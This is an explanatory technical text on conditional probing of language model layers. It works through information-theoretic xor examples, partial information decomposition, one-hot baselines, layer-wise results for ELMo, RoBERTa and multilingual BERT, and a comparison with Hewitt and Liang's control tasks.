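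The layer that copies the baseline scores zero even though it encodes Y perfectly. A layer with the same value for every token would also score zero, so a zero does not show that the layer lacks the property. A probe on the layer alone distinguishes the two cases, because its loss is near zero for the copy and 1 bit for the constant layer.

### A layer that recodes the baseline

Now let the baseline be two independent fair bits, B = (b₁, b₂), and let Y be their exclusive or (xor), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The layer contains Y itself, so φ = Y. Since B determines Y, the conditional mutual information is again 0.

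An affine probe on B, however, can do nothing with it. With two labels, the probe's forecast depends on a single number, the log-odds of Y = 1:

s = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c

The loss in bits is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is s if Y is 1 and −s if Y is 0. The four equally likely inputs have these margins:

| b₁, b₂ | Y | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −c |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
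| 1, 1 | 0 | −(w₁ + w₂ + c) |

The margins add up to zero for any weights. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, the average loss is at least the loss at zero margin, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. So H_V(Y|B) is 1 bit, the same as with no input. A single large weight on φ then brings the loss close to zero, so the conditional V-information is 1 bit.

The layer's contribution is different when measured by accuracy. The affine rule "predict 1 unless both bits are 0" is right for three of the four inputs, so the layer would raise the best affine accuracy by 25 points, from 75% to 100%. An affine probe trained to minimise log loss would not learn that rule, because its loss is lowest when it predicts 50% for every input.

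In a linguistic version of this example, the four values of B are the embeddings of four word types, and Y marks the nouns. A layer that computes Y from the word's own embedding scores a full bit without using the rest of the sentence. The same effect can occur with real embeddings, because an affine function of RoBERTa-base's 768 embedding coordinates has only 769 adjustable numbers per label and so cannot set the scores of several thousand word types independently.

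Whether the bit counts as a finding depends on the research question. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how language models represent future options, points out that the input to a deterministic model constrains everything that follows. It therefore aims to identify how a model organises existing information, and recoding is a real result for that purpose. But recoding is a confound for a researcher who wants to know what the network has drawn from context.

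### A layer that matters only in combination

In the third case, B and φ are the two coin tosses from the earlier example, and Y is now their xor. The tosses are fair and independent, and Y can be determined only from both together, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

An affine probe on B and φ has the same four inputs as in the table of margins, with φ in place of b₂. Its loss cannot fall below 1 bit, and the conditional V-information is 0. A probe with two hidden units can solve the problem:

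h₁ = max(0, B + φ)

h₂ = max(0, B + φ − 1)

The combination h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ, so it equals Y. As the weight on this combination grows, the loss approaches zero, and the conditional V-information is 1 bit.

Something similar could occur in a language model. Suppose half the words are usually nouns and half are usually verbs, and each word has the other tag in 10% of its uses. Suppose also that one coordinate of a layer is 1 for these unusual uses and 0 otherwise. The word and the coordinate together determine the tag, so the coordinate removes the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain when only the word is known. But a value of 1 means "verb" for some words and "noun" for others. An affine probe has to give the coordinate the same weight for every word, and by symmetry the best weight is zero.

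The conditional scores, in bits, are as follows.

| Case | Shannon | Affine probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ repeats B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ recodes B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| φ combines with B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With an affine probe, the score is positive in the xor case where the Shannon value is zero, and zero in the xor case where the Shannon value is positive. Adding a hidden layer lowers the score in the first case, because the probe can then compute the xor from the baseline alone. It raises the score in the second, because the probe can then compute the xor from the two inputs together.

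### Unique information and synergy

Conditional mutual information itself combines two kinds of contribution. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two sources reveal about a variable into four parts. Redundancy is what either source would reveal alone, each source may have unique information that the other lacks, and synergy is what only the two together reveal. For a baseline and a layer:

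I(B;Y) = redundancy + unique to B

I(B,φ;Y) = redundancy + unique to B + unique to φ + synergy

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

I(φ;Y|B) = unique to φ + synergy

The layer that repeats the baseline has 1 bit of redundancy, which conditioning on the baseline removes. The layer that is informative only when combined with the baseline has 1 bit of synergy. Williams and Beer also use xor to introduce synergy.

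Affine probes can detect some synergy. Let Y and N be independent fair bits, with B = Y + N and φ = N. The layer is pure noise, so on its own it carries no information about Y. The baseline determines Y when it is 0 or 2 but not when it is 1, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. An affine probe can recover Y exactly by subtracting φ from B, so the conditional V-information is 0.5 bits, all of it synergy. The affine family fails on xor because the layer's effect on the label reverses with the value of the baseline, and an affine function can only add the separate effects of the layer and the baseline.

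Researchers disagree about how to calculate the four parts. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources provide about each outcome of Y, averaged over outcomes. Suppose Y is a pair of independent fair bits, B copies one, and φ copies the other. Each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, so by this definition they share 1 bit of redundancy and have no unique information, even though they are independent. The remaining bit counts as synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this definition does not fully capture the concept of redundancy and proposes another. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites more than a dozen papers on how to define or estimate the parts.

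The dispute does not affect the conditional score, which depends only on the sum of unique information and synergy. In the example with two copied bits, that sum is 1 bit however a theory divides it. The score cannot separate the two parts, but a probe on the layer alone sometimes can. If the layer alone provides no information about the property, it has no unique information, so everything it adds beyond the baseline must be synergy.

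### One-hot identity and embeddings

When the baseline is the word, whether a layer can get credit for recoding the word depends on the form in which the probe receives it. Hewitt and colleagues describe conditioning on word identity as a direct solution to the concern that some layers make the word easier to identify than others. But their experiments condition on the layer-zero embedding, and an affine probe cannot extract from that embedding everything the word's identity determines, so a later layer can still get credit for recoding the word.

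A one-hot vector has one coordinate for each word type, with a 1 for the word in question and 0 everywhere else. It leaves an affine probe no such limits:

1. Multiplying W_B by a one-hot vector selects the column of W_B that belongs to the word, so the probe can learn a separate set of scores for every word type.
2. If those scores are the logarithms of the true tag frequencies for the word, softmax returns exactly those frequencies. (For tags that never occur with the word, the probe can come as close to zero as needed.) No predictor can do better from the word alone, so H_V(Y|B) = H(Y|B).
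3. With the layer added, the affine family can at most equal the family of all functions, so H_V(Y|B,φ) ≥ H(Y|B,φ).
4. Subtracting gives I_V(φ→Y|B) ≤ I(φ;Y|B).

If the layer is a function of the word type alone, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and since conditional V-information is never negative, it must be zero too. In the recoding example, a one-hot baseline would have four coordinates, one for each possible pair of bits. An affine probe could then learn the xor from the baseline alone by assigning an answer to each coordinate, so the layer's score would fall from 1 bit to 0.

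A positive value with a one-hot baseline means that the layer contains information about the property that varies between occurrences of the same word. A layer that only copied the neighbouring words could also score above zero, so a positive value does not show that the network has learned grammar.

Even with a one-hot baseline, an affine probe cannot capture interactions between the word and the layer. It adds a number learned for each word to a weighted sum of the layer's coordinates, with the same weights for every word. The coordinate that marks unusual uses would still score zero, so the affine score may be far below the conditional mutual information.

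The same idea extends to baselines that are not a list of types. A researcher can let the probe be nonlinear in the baseline but affine in the layer:

softmax(g(B) + W_φ φ + b)

Here g is a flexible function, such as a small neural network. The family satisfies optional ignorance, because the probe can set W_φ to zero or make g constant. If g is flexible enough to make the best possible forecast from B, the four steps above still apply without changes. An affine probe on a one-hot vector is the special case in which g is a lookup table.

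### Words missing from the training data

The four steps are about V-entropies, which are defined for a probe that has learned the right column for every word. But held-out text contains words that never occurred in the probe's training data. Their coordinates were zero on every training example, so training on log loss never changed their columns. If those columns started at zero, the baseline probe gives every unseen word the same forecast.

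A layer can improve on a word-identity baseline just by encoding facts about the word itself. Suppose 4% of held-out tokens are words missing from the probe's training data, half of them nouns and half verbs, and the layer marks words with endings such as "-tion" as nouns. The baseline probe's loss is about 1 bit on each of these tokens. If the endings are reliable, the joint probe's loss on them is almost zero, so the layer adds about 0.04 bits per held-out token on average without using context. An embedding baseline would reduce this effect because the probe makes similar predictions for words with similar vectors, even words it has never seen.

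Rare words cause a related problem. With 30,000 word types and 17 tags, a one-hot baseline needs 510,000 weights, compared with about 13,000 for a RoBERTa-base layer. The weights for many words depend on only one or two examples. If a word occurs once in training, as a noun, the baseline may confidently predict a noun and incur a large loss when the word later appears as a verb. This raises the estimate of H_V(Y|B) and leaves errors for the layer to correct.

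A simple check is to report the score separately for held-out tokens whose word type was common in training. Another option is to give the probe both the one-hot vector and the embedding, so that it can look up familiar words and generalise to new ones. A one-hot baseline is useless when the test data exclude every training word, as in the letter-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*.

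### Simple and expressive families

A simple probe family is the cautious choice for ordinary probing, because adding a hidden layer to an affine softmax probe can only raise the V-information. Hewitt therefore says extraction methods establish lower bounds on the information a network encodes.

The conditional score can rise or fall as the probe family grows. In the recoding case, the layer appears to add 1 bit under an affine probe, but a probe with a hidden layer can extract that bit from the baseline alone. A researcher who chooses a simple probe to avoid overstating what the layer adds may still overstate it, because the probe can miss information in the baseline. A one-hot baseline removes this risk because H_V(Y|B) is already at its Shannon value with affine probes. A larger family that includes the affine probes can only raise the conditional V-information, towards I(φ;Y|B).

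Simple families are useful because they limit how much of the computation the probe can do. An affine probe gives 1 bit in the recoding case, where the network computed the xor, and 0 bits in the interaction case, where the probe would have to compute it. Those are the right scores if the goal is to measure the network's computation. Hewitt chose softmax-affine probes partly for their "inability to learn non-linear combinations of features", and argues that more constrained families give more interesting hypotheses about how a network encodes structure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning with random rewards to study model capability, describes the predictor's own learning as an attribution problem. But *Before the Choice* says that simplicity is not a sufficient criterion for inference by itself. In the recoding case, for example, a simple probe's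 score does not distinguish a network that used context from one that only rearranged information about a single word.

An expressive family of probes is better for finding out whether the layer contains contextual information in any usable form. Conditioning also weakens the usual objection that such a probe may learn the task itself, because subtracting baseline performance removes whatever the probe can learn from the baseline alone. The objection still applies when the probe needs both inputs for its own computation, as with xor. Expressive families also need more data. Xu and colleagues warn that a complex family can overfit, while an overly simple one may miss the relationship between input and label.

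Othello-GPT, the network trained on Othello moves, shows how much the choice can matter. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes predicted the state of the board accurately from the network's internal vectors, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents the board linearly, but with each disc labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move. A disc's colour is an xor of its owner and whose turn it is. The disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. This would explain why linear probes predict the owner well but the colour poorly.

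When Garg used linear probes to predict the labels black, white and empty, the layer's conditional score over a record of disc placements was −0.1 points. With nonlinear probes, accuracy was about 80% from the placements alone and 89% from the layer alone. A well-trained nonlinear probe on both inputs should do at least as well as one on the layer alone, so the layer's nonlinear conditional score should be at least about 9 points. This figure is inferred, because Garg trained only linear probes on both inputs together. It suggests that the first score was near zero because the probes were linear, not because the layer adds no information to the placements.

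Hewitt and colleagues recommend no particular family. They cite work on both sides, along with a 2020 proposal by Pimentel, Saphra, Williams and Cotterell to compare probes at several levels of complexity. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) similarly trains linear and multi-layer probes on the same vectors to predict which ingredients a model will avoid. It uses both types to distinguish missing information from information in a nonlinear form. A baseline that used only how often the model avoids each ingredient was 77.4% accurate, and the best probe was 6.4 percentage points more accurate.

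Comparing affine and nonlinear conditional scores takes four probes: an affine and a nonlinear probe on the baseline, and the same two on the baseline and layer together. If the affine score is high and the nonlinear score is near zero, the layer has probably recoded the baseline. The opposite pattern suggests that the layer adds information the probe must either transform or combine with the baseline before using it. A nonlinear probe on the layer alone helps show which, because it can succeed if the layer encodes the property nonlinearly, but not if the layer is informative only in combination with the baseline.

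## Layer-by-layer results in ELMo and RoBERTa

Probing studies before 2021 generally found that part of speech is most readable in a language model's lower layers and less readable near the top. This decline could mean that the upper layers lose information derived from context, or that they lose information about the word itself, which the embedding layer also provides. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to distinguish these explanations in ELMo and RoBERTa.

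### What earlier studies had concluded

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, probed three bidirectional language models: a four-layer recurrent network, a six-layer Transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Linear probes for part of speech were most accurate, at between 97.2% and 97.4%, on the first layer of the recurrent network, the second of the Transformer and the third of the convolutional network. Probes for phrase structure did best at the same layer or higher, and results on a test of matching pronouns to the nouns they refer to were best near the top. Peters and colleagues concluded that the layers of all three models progress from word form to local syntax to longer-range relations. They had already reported that a linear classifier on the first layer of the original two-layer ELMo came close to the best taggers of the time.

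Hewitt and colleagues also cite Zhang and Bowman for the claim that the first layer holds more syntax than the second. Zhang and Bowman trained their own recurrent networks, and the first layer did better than the second on part of speech in those trained to translate, to reproduce their input or to predict a neighbouring sentence. But in the bidirectional language models, which most resemble ELMo, the two layers did about equally well. With the largest training set, accuracy was 96.7% on the first layer and 96.9% on the second.

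In one of the untrained networks, which had learned no grammar, the difference was much larger, 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second. Differences in how easily a probe can identify the words could therefore also distort comparisons between a trained network's layers.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that the layers in BERT most predictive of each linguistic property follow the order of a traditional language-processing system. Part of speech comes first, then syntactic dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) reviews this work and describes another 2019 comparison, in which ELMo's higher layers were more specialised for particular tasks, while BERT's showed no such trend.

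### The 2021 experiments

Hewitt and colleagues trained probes for five properties. The first two were part-of-speech tags, one from a coarse set of 17 and the other from a finer set specific to English. The third was the dependency label, the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. The fourth was named entities, such as the names of people, places and organisations. The fifth was the sentiment of a whole sentence, positive or negative.

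The data for the first four properties came from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus of English. OntoNotes records phrase structure rather than dependencies, so Hewitt and colleagues used a program to convert the phrase structure into dependencies. The sentiment labels came from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. All the published scores are for the development sets, which researchers normally use for tuning, rather than for test sets.

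The affine probe's input was the vector of one word for the first four properties, and the average of all the word vectors in the sentence for sentiment. When RoBERTa split a word into pieces, Hewitt and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces. They used layer zero as the baseline throughout and trained the probes needed to compute both the baselined and the conditional score of every later layer.

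### ELMo's two contextual layers

The scores for ELMo, in bits, are as follows.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
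| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The baselined scores agree with the earlier finding that syntax is more readable in the first layer. But conditioning on layer zero reduces the difference between the layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for coarse part-of-speech tags, and from 0.04 to 0.01 bits for the finer tags. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, so each of these differences could be off by up to 0.01.

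After comparing the two layers with control tasks, Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer's advantage came partly from making the word easier to identify. The conditional scores support this explanation. For coarse part of speech, layer zero (the embedding) adds 0.02 bits to the first layer and 0.04 to the second, so the second layer has lost more of what the embedding provides. But the first layer still scores slightly higher after conditioning, so word identity explains only part of its advantage.

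For dependency labels, the first layer keeps most of its lead, which shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. This makes sense because a word's grammatical relation depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. "Dog" has the same embedding whether it is a subject or an object. The results for named entities and sentiment barely change.

### Part of speech across RoBERTa's twelve layers

RoBERTa-base has twelve contextual layers, so it shows the trend in more detail. Hewitt and colleagues plotted the scores and published the underlying losses in tables, so the scores below are calculated by subtracting losses. At layer 4, for example, adding layer zero still reduces the loss by 0.008 bits, from 0.117 to 0.109. The conditional score is 0.335 − 0.109 = 0.226 bits, compared with a baselined score of 0.219.

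| Layer | Baselined score | Conditional score | What layer zero still adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.028 |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.043 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.045 |

The last column is the gap I_V(B→Y|φ) from the identity that links the two scores. In every row, it differs by 0.001 from the conditional score minus the baselined score because the two baseline probes' results differ by that amount.

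The baselined score peaks at layer 4 and falls by a fifth by layer 12, while the conditional score peaks at layer 8 and falls by less than 4% by layer 12. The conditional score stays between 0.224 and 0.227 bits from layer 3 to layer 11, so the exact position of its peak is not very informative.

The identity also shows where the decline in the baselined score comes from. A layer's own loss equals the joint probe's loss plus what layer zero adds. Between layers 4 and 12, the layer's own loss rises by 0.044 bits, from 0.117 to 0.161. Of that rise, 0.007 comes from the joint probe's loss and 0.037 from the growing contribution of layer zero. A probe can therefore recover from the embedding about five sixths of the part-of-speech information that appears to be lost. With layer zero added, the top layer's loss is 0.116 bits, slightly below the 0.117 of layer 4 alone, the best single layer.

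Accuracy shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Probes on a single layer tag 97.6% of words correctly at layer 4 and 96.9% at layer 12. With layer zero added, accuracy is 97.7% at every layer from 4 to 11 and 97.5% at layer 12. The pattern is similar for the finer English tags, where the baselined score falls from 0.212 bits at layer 4 to 0.162 at layer 12, while the conditional score falls only from a peak of 0.220 to 0.213.

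Part-of-speech information from context thus remains accessible to an affine probe through RoBERTa's top layer, while word-level information becomes less accessible. When the baseline is an embedding, though, some of the conditional score may come from the layer re-encoding the word itself rather than from context.

Hewitt and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2021 paper that "properties like part-of-speech are accessible at deeper layers" than researchers had thought. This is right for part of speech if "accessible at deeper layers" means that the information persists there, not that it first appears there, because layer 1 already has a conditional score of 0.194 bits, about 85% of the maximum. The plural "properties" is too broad, since they found this change of trend only for the two sets of part-of-speech tags.

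### Dependency labels, named entities and sentiment

The same arithmetic gives the following scores, in bits, for the other three properties in RoBERTa.

| Property | Baselined, best layer | Baselined, layer 12 | Conditional, best layer | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 0.841 (layer 4) | 0.722 | 0.873 (layer 4) | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 (layers 4 to 6) | 0.200 | 0.228 (layer 5) | 0.206 |
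| Sentiment | 0.181 (layer 7) | 0.060 | 0.188 (layer 7) | 0.076 |

The best layers are almost the same under both methods, and both scores decline towards the top layers. For dependency labels, conditioning reduces the decline from 14% to 10%. Layer zero, the embedding layer, adds 0.034 bits to layer 4 and 0.064 bits to layer 12. That increase accounts for about a quarter of the rise in the layer's own loss between layers 4 and 12, and the rest is information that the embedding cannot restore.

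Sentiment scores decline most steeply. Between layers 7 and 12, the baselined score falls by two thirds and the conditional score by 60%. For sentiment, the earlier conclusion that the middle layers are best still holds under conditional probing, so a decline in a baselined score does not always come from layers losing information about word identity.

Sentiment also appears in later layers than the other properties. A probe on the average of the layer-zero vectors classifies 80.8% of sentences correctly, presumably because words such as "dull" and "superb" are strong evidence of sentiment. The first contextual layer adds almost nothing, with a baselined score of −0.002 bits and a conditional score of 0.006 bits. Most of the improvement comes in layers 3 to 5, and accuracy reaches 87.7% at layer 7.

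Peters and colleagues offered a possible reason for the decline near the top. They found that the middle layers of their models were the most useful for other tasks, and concluded that the top layers specialise in language modelling. RoBERTa's top layers may similarly lose sentence-level information that does little to help predict a masked word. The conditional scores are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

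Some of the smallest differences are clearly noise. At layer 8, adding layer zero raised the named-entity loss from 0.168 to 0.171 bits, even though an extra input cannot raise the V-entropy of an affine family. The contrast between part of speech and sentiment is far larger than errors of this size.

### Measuring gains from one layer to the next

A conditional score that stays flat across layers does not show that each layer encodes the same facts. Layers 4 and 12 could both add about 0.22 bits beyond the embedding while resolving different ambiguous words. A score relative to layer zero also does not show how much each layer adds beyond the one below it. To measure that, Kunz and Kuhlmann used the previous layer as the baseline.

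They call a score relative to layer zero global and a score relative to the previous layer local. If Acc is a probe's accuracy and lᵢ is layer i, the two local scores are

local baselined = Acc(lᵢ) − Acc(lᵢ₋₁)

local conditional = Acc([lᵢ; lᵢ₋₁]) − Acc(lᵢ₋₁)

Kunz and Kuhlmann computed all four kinds of score for seven BERT models, each trained on a different language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. Their probe was a small network with 64 hidden units. They drew the probing data for each language from 1,000 sentences and averaged accuracy over ten training runs.

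They split the part-of-speech results into tokens that have their word's most frequent tag and tokens that don't, such as "record" used in its less common role. They also trained probes to find a word's parent (the word it depends on in the syntax tree) and its grandparent (the parent's parent). The table shows the average position of the best layer across the seven models.

| What the probe predicts | Global baselined | Global conditional | Local baselined | Local conditional |
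|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tags | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

In the first two columns, conditioning on layer zero moves the best layer deeper, especially for part of speech, which confirms the general pattern from 2021. But in four of the seven models, the conditional score peaked earlier for the less frequent tags than for the most frequent ones. If the upper layers preserve mainly what the embedding lacks, which is the obvious explanation for the general pattern, the less frequent tags should have peaked later. In English BERT, the conditional score for the less frequent tags also fell more steeply towards the top. The score for the most frequent tags dropped more only in Czech and Turkish.

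This makes it less likely that the upper layers specifically preserve the unusual uses of words. It does not refute the RoBERTa result, because dividing tokens into these two grois not the same as separating information inside the embedding from information outside it. Some test words do not appear in the probe's small training set, so the probe may not have learned their usual tags, and context can help predict those tags too. The experiments also differ in the model, the probe family and the measure. Where a conditional curve is nearly flat, as for part of speech in RoBERTa, tiny differences determine which layer ranks best.

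The largest gains appear much lower in the network when measured by local scores. Kunz and Kuhlmann divided each layer's positive local conditional gain by the sum of these gains over all layers. On average, the first three layers accounted for about 76% of the total for both groups of tags, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents. They concluded that the most important features for these tasks are surprisingly shallow, since most of the gain comes as soon as the network can use any context.

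A similar calculation on the RoBERTa losses, using local baselined scores in bits, covers more properties. The first layer alone accounts for 87% of the fall in loss between layer zero and the best layer for coarse part of speech, 78% for named entities, and 76% for dependency labels. For sentiment, however, the first layer contributes nothing, and layers 3 to 5 account for 78%. The first layers therefore seem to dominate only on word-level tasks, at least in this model.

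Where a property is located thus depends on whether local or global scores are used. Kunz and Kuhlmann compare the network with a traditional pipeline, in which part-of-speech tagging is located at the stage that adds the tags, even if later stages keep them. By that standard, part of speech belongs to RoBERTa's first layer, but by the global conditional score it is about equally available from layer 3 to layer 11. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim about a property's location has to specify which kind of score it is based on.

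The percentages from the local conditional scores need to be read with care because these scores don't add up to the difference between the last layer and layer zero. Local baselined scores add up to it exactly, since every intermediate accuracy cancels, but each local conditional score conditions only on the layer immediately below. A fact that is readable in layer 2, unreadable in layer 3 and readable again in layer 4 therefore counts as a gain twice. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that this could matter in Transformers, where information can skip layers through direct connections. Their method also replaces negative gains with zero, so random fluctuations in the later layers can add to the total but never subtract from it.

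In practice, the two local scores gave nearly the same results, and Kunz and Kuhlmann say that researchers can reasonably use the simpler one. The differences between models were a bigger problem. The first layer's share of the gain for the most frequent tags ranged from 0% in German and Turkish to 44% in Finnish. The models differ in language, training data and some training details, so the experiment cannot show which of these is responsible. Results from a single network, including those for RoBERTa, may not hold for others.

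### Layer studies of newer models

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the experiment on a newer language model with layer zero as the condition, though one may exist. Recent layer-by-layer studies of text models have used ordinary probes to investigate related questions.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained classifiers on every layer of various modern language models to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear classifiers predict the lemma less accurately from deeper layers, but inflection remains predictable throughout. This resembles the RoBERTa result, in which word identity fades and grammar persists, but it is weaker evidence about the use of context. "Walked" has a past-tense ending in any sentence, so a layer could score well on inflection without using the surrounding words. Conditioning on layer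 zero would remove most of what the word form alone contributes to the score.

*Where meaning lives* (2026) raises a different concern about layer comparisons, which is that the best layer may depend on how a word's vector is extracted from the model. It uses linear probes to look for 58 psycholinguistic features in ten Transformers, with three extraction methods. Hewitt and colleagues used only one method, averaging the vectors of a word's pieces, so their experiments do not show how much their layer curves depend on that choice.

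In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and measured nine levels of acoustic and linguistic structure in their layers. They used a different kind of baseline, a similar network trained on non-speech sounds. This helps show which structure comes from learning speech and which comes from processing sound in general. Because they analyse the speech networks and the baseline separately, the comparison is closer to baselined probing than to conditional probing.

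de Heer Kloots and colleagues found that the training objective strongly affects which layers encode which structures. They also cite earlier work on Wav2Vec2, a speech model whose linguistic information peaks in the middle layers and then drops sharply. After further training on transcription, the same model keeps that information into its final layers. The decline near the top of a network may therefore depend on what the network learned to predict, which is another reason not to assume that RoBERTa's curves apply to models trained differently.

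## How conditioning compares with control tasks

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test how well a probe can memorise arbitrary facts about words. Hewitt and colleagues later compared ELMo's two layers to settle a question left open at the time. Control tasks and conditional probing both address the concern that probes rely on word identity, but they rank the layers in opposite orders.

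### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang start from a real task, such as assigning one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus. For each word type, they draw one tag at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in the corpus. Every token of that word then gets that tag, regardless of context. In "they record the record", both tokens of "record" might be tagged as determiners.

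The network was not trained on these random tags, so a probe can predict them reliably only by identifying the word from the vector and applying the tag it learned for that word. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data. Its highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in that data, plus correct guesses on the rest.

The recipe also works for finding a word's parent in the syntax tree. Each word type gets a randomly chosen rule that always picks the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word as the parent.

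Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang obtained these percentages for part of speech on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
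| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task. The small gain in tagging may therefore come from the probe's greater ability to memorise. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowers tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2 points, so the other 990 units hardly matter for tagging. Dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not make this probe more selective.

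A probe with low selectivity can still be a better choice than a simpler one. For finding a word's parent, a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate on the real task and 93.0% on the random rules, so its selectivity was −0.7. But the simpler probe reached only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the more flexible probe in such a case, because some syntactic information is not available to the simpler one.

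### Two rankings of ELMo's layers

Hewitt and Liang then kept the linear probe and changed the representation. They compared ELMo's two contextual layers with the randomly weighted network described earlier, which processes ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
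| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower because it scores 6.0 points higher on the control task. This led Hewitt and Liang to suspect that part of the first layer's accuracy comes from word identity, which may be easier to read from that layer because it is closer to the embeddings.

They used the same reasoning to argue that the second layer has learned something about part of speech, even though its accuracy is almost the same as the random network's. The second layer's probe is much worse at identifying words, so they argued that it must reach that accuracy by using something the network learned. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a layer could encode each word's usual tag without making the individual word identifiable. Its control accuracy would then be low, even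 though its tagging accuracy came from the word alone.

When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on layer zero, ELMo's first layer kept about half its lead over the second, so conditional probing still ranks it higher, although selectivity ranks it lower. The rankings are compatible because the first layer can add slightly more to the embedding than the second and also make words much easier to identify. Conditional probing measures only what a layer adds. Selectivity falls when words are easier to identify, and that difference outweighs the first layer's small advantage in tagging.

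### What each method subtracts

Let C be the random tag in the control task. If both methods used log loss, they would estimate these differences:

selectivity: H_V(C|φ) − H_V(Y|φ)

conditional score: H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,φ)

Both methods compare two probes, but selectivity varies only the label between them and conditional probing varies only the input. Most of the other differences follow from this.

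| | Control task | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Representation and probe family | Property, baseline and probe family |
| Subtracted | Score on random tags | Score on the real property from the baseline alone |
| Unit | Difference between accuracies on two tasks | Bits, or points of accuracy, on the property |
| Probe's capacity | Shows how well the probe memorises words from this layer | Does not measure it |
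| Main weakness | Leaves word-level information in the score | Does not detect an over-flexible probe |

A selectivity of 26 points is the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on a different set of labels, so it does not mean that the layer accounts for 26% of the tags. A conditional score of 0.22 bits means that the layer reduces uncertainty about the real tag by 0.22 bits beyond the baseline.

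The earlier language with two tags shows how selectivity still includes word-level information. A quarter of its tokens are ambiguous words, and knowing only the word allows 87.5% accuracy. Suppose the vocabulary is large, no word is especially common and every test word occurs in training. Accuracy on the control task is then about 50% unless the layer identifies individual words. The scores below are in percentage points.

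| What the layer encodes | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tag of unambiguous words only | 87.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 |
| The tag of ambiguous words only | 62.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The tag of every token | 100 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| The tag of every token, and the word | 100 | 100 | 0 | 12.5 |

A layer that encodes only what the word determines has a selectivity of 37.5 points, three times that of a layer that resolves every ambiguous case. Adding the word's identity to a layer that encodes every tag lowers its selectivity from 50 points to 0, even though this removes no information from the layer. A researcher could not tell from either result what information the network took from context.

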